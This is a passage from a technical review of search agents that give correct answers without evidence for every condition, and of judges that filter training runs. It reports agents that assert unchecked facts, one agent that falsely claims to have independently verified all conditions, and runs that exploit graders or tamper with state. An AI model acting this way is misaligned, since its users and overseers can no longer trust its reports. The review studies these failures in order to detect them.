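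Verification can also help find such faults. *K-BrowseComp* inspected the question by hand whenever a model's concrete answer differed from the gold one. A developer could likewise inspect the question when a run has full evidence but fails the answer match, instead of discarding the run.

### Checking for show

If developers reward agents for appearing to check conditions, they may get agents that don't really check them. Ko and colleagues describe a question about which rabbi had worked for congregations in both Philadelphia and West Hartford, Connecticut. The agent found Stephen Fuchs, who had led the Connecticut congregation, and then repeatedly searched for his name together with the Philadelphia congregation's. The results included a wedding he had officiated, and the agent gave him as its answer. The right answer was Abraham Feldman, who had worked in Philadelphia from 1920 to 1925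 before moving to Connecticut. The agent had searched several times for evidence on the decisive condition, but each time it was looking for support for a candidate it had already chosen.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) annotated errors in 2,790 runs and found that failures of evidence cluster in the steps where agents verify sources and write the answer. A filter that counts tool calls or detects a paragraph of checking would miss these failures.

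An answer can be wrong even when a passage supports every condition. One task in *DRNOISE* asks which supplier both held a current safety certificate and delivered its three March shipments on time. The certificate and delivery records point to Brindle Components, but a trade review wrongly says that Orison Fabrication met both conditions. An agent could quote the review for each condition and appear to have verified everything. Adding one such document to each task lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%, and three other strong models lost between 70 and 88 points. Agents often retrieved accurate records and still gave the false answer, and instructions to verify recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The rule therefore also has to account for evidence against the answer and give more weight to original records than to summaries.

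### Weaker rules

One alternative is to let the agent stop once no rival candidate remains. This rule accepts the run with the complete list of conservatory teachers, which a strict filter would discard. *CMASS* (2026), a collection of search tasks, applies a version of it to its own questions. A documented fact must show that each plausible candidate found during the audit either qualifies or fails a named condition, and a failed search can't prove either. *CMASS* acknowledges that finding no more candidates doesn't prove there are none. The rule therefore works well for closed lists, but applying it on the open web requires judging whether the agent has looked hard enough.

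Another is to check the most discriminating conditions first. Suppose ten rivals remain, and one in a hundred such composers wrote a folk-tale opera while one in four died in an Olympic year. Checking the opera leaves 0.1 expected rivals, while checking the year leaves 2.5. This order is just as rigorous, because a wrong candidate usually fails early and a right one still goes through every check. If the agent instead stops after the rarest conditions, the result depends on its estimate of how rare each condition is. A student that copies the early stop without the estimate may learn to rely on whichever clue looks most unusual, much as the agents in *PhantomEnvironments* came to rely on rare attributes.

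The agent could also give an answer and say which conditions it hasn't verified. The short composer run would then end with "Composer A, but I have not confirmed the birthplace, the law studies or the year of death". This is still a guess, but the user can see that, and a student that copies it learns to report what it hasn't verified. The danger is that the agent adds the disclaimer instead of searching. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for long web searches, has a rule that could limit this. It marks a result as "unverifiable" only when the cited page can't be opened. Missing citations and unsupported claims count as incorrect, even if a page was also inaccessible. A training filter could similarly accept an unverified condition only if the run shows a real attempt to verify it.

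## How often correct answers rest on unchecked conditions

The effect of requiring evidence for every condition depends on how often agents answer correctly without checking them all. Ko and colleagues measured this using the ledger behind their definition of an underverified answer. The most accurate agent they tested answered 122 of 215 questions correctly, but 41 of those correct answers lacked evidence for at least one condition.

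### The questions and the ledger

The questions came from five benchmarks: 99 from BrowseComp, 43 from DeepSearchQA, 33 from FRAMES, 28 from LiveDRBench and 12 from WebWalkerQA. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, broke each candidate question into the things it mentions and the conditions on them. Ko and colleagues kept only questions like the composer one, in which at least three independent conditions apply to a single answer.

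The same model also keeps the ledger of evidence and beliefs, which Ko and colleagues call the Epistemic Ledger. It records which candidates the agent is pursuing, holding in reserve or rejecting, so that a half-checked candidate the agent later drops doesn't count against the agent.

One published ledger covers a question about a rabbi who had worked for congregations in both Philadelphia and West Hartford. The agent wrongly answered Stephen Fuchs, whose entries are below.

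| Condition | Evidence | Basis for the evidence entry | Agent's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a rabbi | Satisfied | A result calls him Rabbi Fuchs | Affirm |
| Worked for the Philadelphia congregation | Satisfied | A result mentions a wedding he officiated and the congregation's name | Affirm |
| Worked for the West Hartford congregation | Satisfied | He was senior rabbi there until 2011 | Affirm |
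| Held both positions by August 3, 2024 | Refuted | He took a post in Florida in summer 2024 | Unaddressed |

The answer counts as underverified because of the refuted condition. That verdict is right, but two of the four entries look wrong. Officiating at a wedding doesn't show that Fuchs worked for the congregation, so the second condition should be marked unknown. A new post in Florida doesn't refute earlier posts elsewhere, so the fourth entry is doubtful too.

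Ko and colleagues had people check 30 of the ledger's verdicts, half "verified" and half "underverified". Three annotators per run read the question, the search results and the answer, and decided whether the results supported every condition. Their individual judgements matched the ledger 93% of the time, and the majority matched it in all 30 cases. However, all 30 runs had fewer than six rounds of tool calls, while the most accurate agent averaged 48 turns. A long run gives the judging model much more text in which to miss or misread evidence. The annotators also judged only the overall verdict, which can be right even when the entries behind it are wrong, as with Fuchs.

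### Four ways to leave a condition unchecked

Ko and colleagues sort the failures into four patterns.

| Pattern | Evidence | Agent's belief | What it would look like in the composer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Unknown | Affirm | The agent writes that A studied law, but no result mentions it |
| Overlooked refutation | Refuted | Anything but deny | An obituary gives a year without Olympic Games, and the agent still answers A |
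| Premature exit | Unknown | Unaddressed | The agent answers without ever considering A's birthplace |
| Stagnation | Unknown, with no entry changing over the last three steps | Any | The agent repeats the same fruitless search for the opera, then answers |

A run can show several of the four patterns, because stagnation describes how the run went and the other three describe the state it ended in. The four percentages can therefore add up to more than the share of underverified answers.

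### Results for ten agents

Six of the agents were trained for search. Each of the other four paired a prompting method, ReAct or Search-o1, with a gpt-oss model of 20 or 120 billion parameters. The last column below is the column before it divided by accuracy, using the published rounded figures.

| Agent | Accuracy | Underverified, right or wrong | Correct but underverified | Share of correct answers |
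|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% | 19% | 34% |
| WebExplorer | 36.3% | 72.6% | 15% | 41% |
| DR-Tulu | 17.2% | 90.2% | 10% | 58% |
| HybridDeepSearcher | 16.3% | 86.5% | 7% | 43% |
| Search-R1 | 13.0% | 93.5% | 8% | 62% |
| ASearcher | 7.0% | 94.9% | 5% | 71% |
| ReAct, 120B | 39.1% | 76.3% | 22% | 56% |
| ReAct, 20B | 36.3% | 62.8% | 8% | 22% |
| Search-o1, 120B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 13% | 38% |
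| Search-o1, 20B | 24.2% | 76.3% | 11% | 45% |

Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent with 30 billion parameters, gave correct but underverified answers to 19.1% of all questions, or about a third of the questions it answered correctly. With only 122 correct answers, the sampling error on that third is roughly eight percentage points either way. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep all 122 runs, including the underverified ones.

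These results give rough values for the formula for the lucky share of kept runs, where $s$ is the chance of a fully verified right answer and $g$ is the chance that any other attempt is right. If we treat every correct but underverified answer as lucky, Tongyi DeepResearch has $s \approx 0.38$ and $g \approx 0.31$, and ASearcher has $s \approx 0.02$ and $g \approx 0.05$. ASearcher's underverified attempts were right far less often than Tongyi DeepResearch's, but they made up most of its correct answers because it had so few fully verified ones.

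Not all of these answers should be counted as lucky. An agent may have ruled out every other candidate without checking every condition, or it may have remembered a fact that the ledger counts only if a search returned it. The question can also be faulty. Zhao and colleagues found some of their faulty BrowseComp-Plus questions by inspecting cases where a model gave the gold answer but their method found no support for one of the conditions, or found evidence against it. But they found errors of any kind in only 5% of questions, so faulty questions probably explain a small part of the 19.1%.

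The ledger can also mark a condition as verified when the evidence doesn't support it. This happened in two of the 37 verified answers that Ko and colleagues reviewed because they didn't match the gold answer. Such mistakes typically come from quoted snippets that contain the right keywords but omit the context between them.

Even with these errors, the ledger's labels help predict whether an answer is correct. Tongyi DeepResearch was right on 79% of the questions where its answer was labeled verified and on 37% of those where it was labeled underverified.

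### What changes with more training

Ko and colleagues compared the patterns in three agents trained with reinforcement learning, listed here from least to most intensively trained: Search-R1, WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch. Bare assertions and premature exits became much less common as training intensified, but stagnation persisted and overlooked refutations became more common.

Tongyi DeepResearch stopped before addressing some condition in 33% of its runs, compared with 55% for an untrained agent, ReAct with the 20-billion-parameter model. But it made bare assertions more often, in 20% of its runs compared with 7% for ReAct. Ko and colleagues suggest that longer searches touch on more of the conditions without necessarily settling them, so the agent wrongly claims to have met conditions it would once have ignored. Longer searches could also explain the overlooked refutations, since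 an agent that retrieves more text will come across more evidence against its candidate.

None of this shows what training does to a given model, because the models differ in size and tools. Search-R1 has 7 billion parameters, WebExplorer 8 billion and Tongyi DeepResearch 30 billion. Search-R1 could read only search results, while the other two could also open pages, which makes it easier to find evidence for an obscure condition. Measuring that effect would require auditing the same model before and after training, with the same tools.

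The two sizes of ReAct come closer to a controlled comparison because only the model differs. The larger model was slightly more accurate, but its share of underverified answers was 76.3%, compared with 62.8% for the smaller model, and all four patterns were more common. It gave fully verified correct answers to only 17% of questions, compared with 28% for the smaller model, even though it took slightly more turns. With Search-o1, the larger model had fewer underverified answers, so size has no consistent effect here.

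### Showing agents what they haven't checked

Ko and colleagues tested a list of conditions, called LiveLedger, against a reminder to keep checking. LiveLedger is a live version of the ledger that contains only the evidence entries, and the agent sees it after each search. The ReAct agents are also instructed to reject any candidate with a refuted condition and to answer only when one candidate meets every condition.

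For the larger ReAct agent, LiveLedger clearly beat the reminder on accuracy, but the figures on verification are closer.

| Agent | Accuracy | Underverified | Share of correct answers that are underverified | New candidates per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, 120B | 39.1% | 76.3% | 56% | 0.24 |
| With the reminder | 41.3% | 52.9% | 24% | 0.10 |
| With LiveLedger | 50.7% | 49.8% | 37% | 0.29 |
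| ReAct, 20B | 36.3% | 62.8% | 22% | 0.19 |
| With LiveLedger | 41.4% | 57.7% | 31% | 0.37 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% | 34% | 0.27 |
| With LiveLedger | 58.9% | 51.4% | 29% | 0.43 |

The reminder mostly led the larger ReAct agent to finish checking answers that were already right, and seldom to find a new candidate. LiveLedger raised accuracy by helping the agent abandon wrong candidates and find better ones, but many of the additional correct answers were underverified. A developer who filters only by the final answer would therefore get a set of runs that is 24% underverified with the reminder, compared with 37% with LiveLedger, but the reminder's set would be smaller and require much more searching.

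With LiveLedger, about half of this agent's answers were still underverified, despite the instruction to answer only when every condition had evidence. Premature exits fell by 27 points and stagnation by 15. Ko and colleagues found that of 82 questions that had ended in a premature exit, 38 showed no failure once the agent had the ledger, 19 stagnated instead and 15 ended in a bare assertion. The smaller agent benefited less. Its premature exits fell by 11 points, but stagnation rose by 7 and bare assertions by 6.

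The improvement in verification may be somewhat overstated for the larger agent, because gpt-oss-120b both updates LiveLedger during the run and grades the run afterwards. If it wrongly accepts a snippet as evidence during the run, it may well accept the same snippet again when grading. The improvement in accuracy doesn't have this problem, because GPT-5 graded the answers against the gold answers.

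For Tongyi DeepResearch, neither accuracy nor the share of underverified answers changed by more than chance could explain. LiveLedger cut the agent's average run from 48.1 turns to 16.9, but raised the share of runs with bare assertions by about 8 percentage points. Ko and colleagues note that a table of conditions is unfamiliar input for an agent trained on a different format, so training an agent with the table might work better than adding it afterwards.

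### Conditions that the agent searched for

*SearchAtlas* instead audits each run by turning it into a graph whose nodes are the question, the agent's search queries and the answer. An edge links a query to a later query, or to the answer, if the later node used something the earlier query retrieved. On 100 runs that people had also graphed by hand, the automatic graphs scored 86% on F1, which combines the share of their edges that were correct with the share of the correct edges they found.

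Two of its measures relate to unchecked conditions. For questions with parallel conditions, direct constraint coverage is the share of conditions that appear in the queries whose results directly support the answer. The only query in the short composer run was about conservatory teachers who wrote folk-tale operas, which covers two of the five conditions, so the coverage is 0.4. For questions with a chain of dependent steps, the second measure is the share of conditions addressed along the longest path of evidence to the answer.

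The other measure is reliance on prior knowledge, meaning names or facts that appear in neither the question nor any earlier result. For parallel questions, it is the number of times such material enters the queries that support the answer, divided by the number of those queries. For chains, it indicates only whether the answer itself draws on such material.

The researchers applied these measures to 1,350 runs, in which five agents each attempted the same 270 questions. The agents were Tongyi DeepResearch, WebSailor, MiroThinker, and two versions of the Tongyi system that ran on GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. On 150 BrowseComp questions, Tongyi DeepResearch was right 49.3% of the time, the GPT-5 version 45.3%, MiroThinker 39.3%, WebSailor 14.0%, and the Qwen3 version 4.0%. The GPT-5 version came close to Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy with a median of 21 queries per run, compared with Tongyi DeepResearch's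 67.

A score that combines coverage, prior knowledge and the shape of the graph predicted fairly well which answers were right. On BrowseComp, 55.6% of the runs in the top third by this score had correct answers, compared with 8.4% in the bottom third. Coverage was useful only when it took account of where a condition appeared. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong BrowseComp run by the same agent, the correct run had higher coverage 76% of the time when only queries on the main path to the answer counted, but 46% of the time, no better than chance, when all queries counted. An agent can search for a condition while pursuing one candidate, drop that candidate, and never check the condition for the one it finally names.

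Coverage is a weaker standard than the ledger's because it shows only that the agent searched for something related to a condition, not that the results confirmed it. In one run, the Qwen3 agent settled on Bruno Mars and his group Silk Sonic without evidence and kept searching after finding facts that contradicted the question. The run still scored highly because its queries used the conditions in an orderly way.

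Reliance on prior knowledge was less consistently associated with wrong answers. Runs that relied on it were more often wrong on BrowseComp, but on the 25 parallel questions from DeepSearchQA, correct runs tended to rely on it more, which would make sense if the agents' memories were often right. The researchers also examined 100 runs in which the score and the outcome disagreed, including 32 correct answers with low scores. Most of those 32 came from agents that had searched more than necessary, but a smaller group came from agents that had relied on unverified prior knowledge.

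*SearchAtlas* reports how well its measures predict accuracy, but not the average coverage of each agent's correct answers, so its results can't be compared directly with the 19.1% for Tongyi DeepResearch.

### Errors in successful runs

Wang and colleagues do give an error rate for successful runs, but it covers errors of every kind. Their 2,790 runs came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent frameworks. The researchers divided each run into stretches of work with a single aim. Language models flagged possible errors, and experts checked them against the full run. A stretch counted as an error if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative ideas and mistakes that the agent recovered from didn't count.

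By this standard, 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones contained an error. The overall figure was 67.7%, which implies that about half the runs succeeded and that about 18% of all runs succeeded but contained an error. This is close to the 19.1% that Ko and colleagues found for Tongyi DeepResearch, but that may be a coincidence, because Wang and colleagues also counted errors such as miscalculations and used a different mix of questions. Their experts could also see the gold answer, which may have affected how strictly they judged the successful runs.

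One of the successful runs involved a question about an essay on a nineteenth-century war. One condition was that the essay's author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent delegated the search to a second agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri had given seven such talks. The record contains no tool calls by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent nevertheless repeated the claim, added that it had independently verified all the conditions, and gave the correct title.

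Across all runs, errors were concentrated where agents settled on an answer. Agents made an error in only 2.9% of the stretches they spent retrieving information, but in 60.5% of those spent deciding between candidates and 51.8% of those spent writing the final answer. Gaps in the evidence were the most common type of error, but runs with such gaps were less likely to fail than runs with any of several rarer types, such as not checking a condition. A filter based on the final answer is therefore relatively poor at removing the most common type of error.

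Some audits, such as *SearchAuditor* (2026), examine only failed runs. In these runs, a judge marks each condition as violated or unverified and traces the problem back to where it began. Of Tongyi DeepResearch's 112 underverified answers in the ledger study, such an audit would examine the 71 wrong ones but miss the 41 correct ones.

### Evidence for what the agent chose to claim

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score the evidence behind the final answer instead of the question's conditions. They split the answer into separate claims $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and have a model estimate the probability that the cited evidence $E_i$ supports each one. The grounding score is the geometric mean

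$$G_E = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(c_i \mid E_i)\right)^{1/N}.$$

A single unsupported claim lowers this score sharply. If four claims each have a probability of 0.95 and a fifth has 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.76 but the geometric mean is 0.38.

On their own benchmark, grounding scores ranged from 0.80 for a ReAct agent to 0.97 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent. More accurate models didn't always have higher grounding scores. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most accurate open model, was right 65.8% of the time and scored 0.90, while AgentFounder-30B was right 60.1% of the time and scored 0.95.

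These scores look much better than the ledger's results partly because they measure something easier. An agent that answers "Composer A, who taught at the conservatory in the 1920s" can score close to 1 with evidence for that one claim, without ever looking into the port town or the law degree. The measure misses premature exits because the agent makes no claim about the condition it skipped, though it can catch a bare assertion that reaches the final answer.

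### Stronger agents

Newer agents answer far more BrowseComp questions correctly than the agents in these audits did. Deng and colleagues reported 84.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 83.3% for a 35-billion-parameter model trained on its runs. The ledger study, *SearchAtlas*, *TRACE* and the study by Wang and colleagues all tested agents from 2025, so they don't show how many of the newer agents' correct answers have evidence for every condition.

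A highly accurate agent can still have a large share of underverified correct answers if its unverified attempts are often right. Suppose an agent is right 84.4% of the time. If $g$, the fraction of its unverified attempts that are right, is 0.31, as it is for Tongyi DeepResearch, at most about 8% of its correct answers are underverified. If better memory and judgement raise $g$ to 0.60, the limit rises to 28%, not far below Tongyi DeepResearch's 34%. Among the six trained agents in the ledger study, $g$ was 0.11 or less for the four weakest, 0.19 for WebExplorer and 0.31 for Tongyi DeepResearch, so it may well be higher still in the newest agents.

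## How recorded runs are checked condition by condition

Audits estimate how often correct answers lack evidence, but a developer assembling training data must decide what to do with each run. Checking every condition means working out what the run's tool results establish about its answer. A training set can contain thousands of runs with dozens of tool calls each, so developers usually give this work to a trajectory judge, a language model that reads the whole run.

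### The procedure

A full check has five steps:

1. Split the question into conditions small enough to settle one at a time.
2. For each condition, find the passage in the tool results that bears on it.
3. Decide whether the passage shows that the final answer meets the condition, contradicts it, or leaves it open.
4. Look through the rest of the run for evidence against the answer, and for rival candidates that the agent never resolved.
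5. Keep the run, repair it, or discard it.

The question has to be split into a list of separate conditions because one phrase can contain several facts. "Died in an Olympic year" needs both a year of death and a record that the Games took place that year. *ABSeeker* (2026), a method for crediting individual steps of a search, offers one way to make the list. A model is given the question and its verified answer, searches the web backwards from the answer, and writes down checkable clues, each tied to a page. One training question yielded six clues. Making the list before judging any runs also reveals conditions that nobody can confirm. The list shouldn't require particular pages, because an agent can establish the same fact from another source.

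In the second step, the judge must not fill gaps from memory. If it already knows where Composer A was born, it may overlook that the agent never found out. *SearchAtlas* withholds the gold answer from the judge and instructs it to use no outside knowledge and to treat every fact as unknown unless the record supports it. A training filter should go further and accept only tool results as support, since the record also contains the agent's own assertions. The agent's answer can be compared with the gold answer separately.

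The passage must also be about the right person and the right relation. The rabbi's wedding in Ko and colleagues' ledger would have failed this test.

A contradiction should normally rule a run out, unless the agent later showed that the contradicting source was wrong. Rival answers matter less once every condition has evidence, as long as the question has a single answer. If a second answer also seems to meet every condition, the question may be faulty, and a person should look at it.

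### The two composer runs

In the full composer run, the judge finds a supporting passage for every condition. It must also check that the biography, the staff history, the opera catalogue and the obituary all describe the same composer, since two people can share a name. If they do, and nothing else in the run contradicts these passages, the developer keeps the run.

In the short recorded run, the encyclopedia entry supports the conditions about teaching and the opera, but the judge finds no passage that supports the other three. Nothing in the run contradicts Composer A as the answer. A strict filter would discard this run.

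The developer could also repair the run. The search was reasonable, and the mistake was to answer straight after it. The developer can delete the answer and have the teacher continue from that point, looking for the birthplace, the studies and the year of death. The teacher isn't told that A is the gold answer. If the new results support all three conditions, the developer has a run in which an agent forms a hunch and then checks it. If the teacher can't find the evidence, the developer discards the run.

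A repaired run can mislead the student. Suppose the developer restarts the teacher with a note listing the three missing conditions. The student won't get such a note in real use, so the recorded reasoning has to identify the gaps without it. Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deal with a similar problem in *GrepSeek*. They train an agent to search 21 million Wikipedia passages with shell commands, and build its training runs backwards. One model has the answer and finds documents that lead to it, working from the last step to the first. A second model, which doesn't have the answer, writes the reasoning in forward order. The first model then edits that reasoning so that it leads to the right command using only what the agent has seen so far.

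### What existing filters check

Many filters are much less thorough than the full procedure. *OffSeeker* (2026) removes runs with tool errors, bad formatting or wrong answers, then uses a language model to assess overall quality, which left 33,000 runs. Such a general assessment may not reveal that a run never checked one condition, such as a birthplace.

*WebWatcher* uses a more specific filter. After the answer match, GPT-4o, which also generated the runs, checks whether each tool call and its result fit the context and the aim of that step. It discards runs with hallucinations, contradictions or unjustified calls. This check is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but it would miss the short composer run, which leaves out necessary steps even though each step it takes follows sensibly from the one before. Only the rule requiring at least three tool calls would exclude that run.

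Salemi and colleagues use a judge to flag reasoning or commands that mention people or facts the agent hasn't yet found. They need this check because a model that had the answer helped write the runs. The check would also flag an agent that names Composer A from memory, even if the agent went on to verify all five conditions. It wouldn't flag the short run, where the name comes from a search result. Their test of the final answer is loose, since it requires only one word in common with the gold answer. "Sony Music Entertainment" would pass when the gold answer is "Warner Music Group" because both contain "Music".

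In *SearchArt*, a judge compares the successful runs for each question on correctness, search efficiency, evidence grounding and variety, and keeps a few. None of these criteria refers to the question's individual conditions, and because the judge also considers efficiency, it may keep a short run despite thin evidence. Other rules remove runs with fewer than 3 or more than 100 turns, and runs in which more than 20% of tool calls failed.

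Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTool*, come closest to the full procedure. They train agents to combine several tool calls in one block of code, on questions built from independent conditions that no single call can settle. Their judge checks that tool results support the answer, that the agent read intermediate results correctly, that its conclusions stay consistent, and that the response meets all the task's constraints. The judge assesses each run several times, and they keep the run only if most verdicts are favourable. If a block of code fails while the teacher is still working, the teacher repairs it, and the system checks that the new code has the same purpose.

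*UI-Mate* applies the same all-or-nothing rule to agents that operate graphical interfaces. A judge first rejects tasks that are ambiguous, impossible or complete at the start. It then splits the instruction into deliverables it can verify separately, and keeps the run only if the recorded screens and actions support every one.

*Iris* first drops runs with wrong answers, repetitive text or too few tool calls. A judge then marks each turn in the remaining runs to keep or to mask, and training ignores the masked turns. *Iris* derives the criteria by having the judge criticise sample runs freely and then grouping the faults that recur.

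In principle, masking the final answer in a run that ends with a lucky guess could let the student learn the searches without learning to stop there. But the judge gets only a few turns around the one it is marking, so it can't check whether evidence for a condition turned up much earlier. *Iris* also masks at most 10% of the turns in a run, so a run with fewer than ten turns keeps them all.

| Filter | Main tests besides the answer | Likely effect on the short composer run |
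|---|---|---|
| *WebWatcher* | Consistent steps, at least three tool calls | Discards it for too few calls |
| Salemi and colleagues | No facts before the agent finds them | Keeps it |
| *SearchArt* | Grounding, efficiency, variety, 3 to 100 turns | May discard it for its length or thin evidence |
| Du and colleagues | Tool evidence, consistency, all constraints | Discards it for the three open conditions |
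| *UI-Mate* | Valid task, evidence for every deliverable | Discards it, if each condition counts as a deliverable |
| *Iris* | No repetition, minimum number of calls, poor turns masked | Discards it if it falls below the minimum |

Developers can also make sound runs more common before they filter anything. *Slipstream* (2026) instructs its agent to turn the question's constraints into a checklist and to verify every item or rule it out "with documented evidence". *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) uses a similar checklist. With those instructions, an open model answered 47.8% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with around 8% under the benchmark's default instructions, although the new instructions also changed how the agent planned its searches. Developers still need a filter, because an agent can tick off an item without evidence.

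### Judging a run without knowing the outcome

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* departs furthest from answer matching. The researchers collected two attempts at each of 1,535 command-line tasks. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads each complete run without seeing the reward or any success label. It assesses whether the record is intact, whether evidence from the environment guided the agent's actions, and whether the turns build on one another.

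The judge rejects successful runs that relied on leaked answers, tampered with internal state or bypassed the required interfaces. It keeps some failed runs, such as those in which the agent identified the cause of a problem or recovered from an error. It kept 2,852 of 3,070 runs, or about 93%. That figure doesn't show how strict the judge is, because it also depends on how many of the runs were flawed.

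The developers also look for shortcuts in the tasks themselves. In one task, an agent had to calibrate data from a simulated radio telescope, and it passed by calling fitting routines that the environment supplied. The developers removed the routines, so the next agent had to write its own fitting method and revise it when the errors were too large. Filtering only the runs would have left them to either accept the easy success or discard the task.

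For a search agent, withholding the outcome from the judge has a clear benefit, since a judge that is told the answer is right may excuse missing evidence. Keeping failed runs is riskier because the student would learn to write the wrong answers they end with, so the developer would have to mask each wrong answer or replace it with a statement of what remained unresolved. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains data-analysis agents, is more cautious and keeps a small share of runs with local mistakes, provided that the agent corrects or safely bypasses them and ends with an acceptable answer.

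### How often the judge is wrong

A strict rule multiplies the judge's mistakes, because a run has to pass on every condition. Suppose a question has six conditions. The judge wrongly rejects a supported condition 5% of the time and wrongly accepts an unsupported one 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. Then

$$P(\text{keep} \mid \text{sound run}) = 0.95^6 \approx 0.74, \qquad P(\text{keep} \mid \text{one gap}) = 0.10 \times 0.95^5 \approx 0.08.$$

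The filter rejects about a quarter of the sound runs. It passes about 8% of runs with one gap and less than 1% of runs with two.

Tongyi DeepResearch gave 122 correct answers, 41 of them underverified. If every question had six conditions and every underverified answer had a single gap, this judge would keep about 60 of the 81 sound runs and 3 of the 41 underverified ones. The underverified share would fall from 34% to about 5%. On much harder questions, where 5% of attempts are verified and a tenth of the rest are right by luck, the underverified share would fall from 66% to 17%.

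Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that confuses Composer A with a namesake may wrongly accept several conditions at once, so runs with many gaps would pass more often than the calculation predicts. False rejections do less damage when they cluster, because they fall on fewer runs and more sound runs are kept.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured a judge's errors on a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced 100 flawless runs, and a program made 300 flawed ones by planting a single fault in each. In 50 of the flawed runs, the agent paid a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, but its reply was identical to the one in the flawless run. A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check each step caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on the flawless runs. Because there were only 100 flawless runs, the true false-alarm rate could still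 be as high as 3.6%.

The same judge caught only 18% of the faults in which the reply contained an invented statement. Nearly all the ones it caught were versions of one sentence out of four. It passed a run in which the reply said that the agent had cancelled a subscription that no tool result mentioned. A search agent makes the same kind of claim when it says without evidence that Composer A studied law. The judge therefore probably needs a separate instruction to compare each claim in the answer with the tool results, but Mohammadi didn't test this.

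A model's own faults were also harder to catch than planted ones. When a model handled 60 cases, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which stopped too early. The judge flagged 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if the matter were settled, much like the agent in the short composer run. A miss rate of 7 in 13 is far higher than the 10% in the calculation, though the sample is tiny and the judge was a small model. An even smaller judge (8 billion parameters) flagged 397 of the 400 scripted runs, including every flawless one.

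Du and colleagues use a majority vote, which will help only to the extent that their judge makes different mistakes each time. If three verdicts on a run were independent and two had to be favourable, 83% of sound runs in the six-condition example would pass, as would fewer than 2% of runs with one gap. In Mohammadi's test, however, three votes tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the invented statements, and in 32 of those cases none of the three verdicts had flagged the run.

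An automatic test can miss a large share of real cases even when few of the runs it leaves unflagged contain one. Deng and colleagues had annotators review their test for answers named before any evidence, and the annotators found such answers in only 3% of the runs the test hadn't flagged. But if the test flags 11% of all runs, as it did on FORT questions, the runs it missed make up about a fifth of the real cases.

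Developers can test a search judge the way Mohammadi did, by taking runs that people have verified, deleting the passage for one condition, and seeing whether the verdict changes. *SearchArt* describes a related tool that looks for agents exploiting the grader during reinforcement learning. The tool's developers accept a new version only if it catches at least 95% of known cases and flags fewer than 5% of clean runs, which is a useful standard.

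### Why counting tool calls is a weak substitute

Minimums are popular because a program can easily count tool calls. *Iris* says that its minimum filters out "lucky or trivial solutions". But the short composer run would pass the three-call minimum in *WebWatcher* if it added one or two searches on any subject, while a run that found all five conditions in one encyclopedia entry would fail. The count also depends on the tools, since a single call in *HyperTool* can contain a program that runs several searches.

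*UNIBROWSE* describes two successful runs on a question that ends with identifying a bird in a logo. Both runs covered all five required pieces of evidence. One took a direct route. The other kept rewording its searches and hit a dead end, which made it about two thirds longer by the developers' measure but added no evidence.

A minimum can also work badly with a preference for short runs. In its later training rounds, *Iris* keeps the shortest successful run that reaches the minimum. That run may be a lucky one with just enough wasted calls to qualify.

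A better measure is how much of the required evidence the agent saw. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) measure this in *DataTrace* for agents that look for faults in databases. They plant each fault themselves, so they know which tables and records connect it to the visible error. In one example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name the right table, but one inspected the whole path of evidence and the other only a third of it. Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer a lucky guess if the agent inspected less than half of the path, and they keep only the other correct runs for their training pool.

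A threshold of half is lenient for a question like the composer one, because a run with evidence for three of the five conditions would pass. The measure is also based on just one path per task, so an agent that established the cause another way can score too low.

### What strict filters cost

Strict filters can skew the training data towards easy questions. With a 5% false rejection rate per condition, 86% of sound runs pass on a question with three conditions, but only 54% pass on a question with twelve. Hard questions also produce fewer sound runs, and their evidence is often in obscure sources that a judge may misread.

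Even a filter that checks only whether the task succeeded can shift the data toward easier tasks. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a program that tests the results of command-line tasks passed 25,400 of 35,100 runs on tasks within one workspace. On harder tasks that spanned several workspaces, it passed 3,500 of 7,100. Runs on the harder tasks therefore fell from 17% of the data to 12%.

Developers can compensate by making more attempts at hard questions or by repairing runs instead of discarding them. *UI-Mate* tracks which skills its data covers and generates more tasks where runs are scarce. When a skill has plenty of runs but the filter rejects many of them, *UI-Mate*'s developers suspect a problem with the tasks or the environment. They also balance the data by task length so that short tasks don't crowd out long ones. For search questions, a high rejection rate could equally mean that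 the judge is unreliable on long runs, so someone should read a sample of the rejected runs.

The closest published comparisons test broader filters, and none isolates the effect of requiring evidence for every condition. *ClawTrack* (2026) compares 5,000 runs that scored highest for process quality with 5,000 random runs that had correct outcomes. Agents trained on the high-scoring runs performed better at all three model sizes, but the scoring added about 21% to the input tokens used to run the agents. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), filtering on behaviour alone gave a higher overall score than filtering on outcomes alone (30.66 against 26.13), although the outcome filter improved results in 8 of 12 settings and the behaviour filter in 7.

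## Whether models trained by imitation pick up the shortcut

Strict filters cost developers data and computing, which is worthwhile only if lucky runs do some damage in training. For that, three things have to be true:

- The student copies how the teacher searches and when it stops, as well as what it answers.
- The copied habit makes the student worse on new questions.
- Removing lucky runs from the training data makes the student better.

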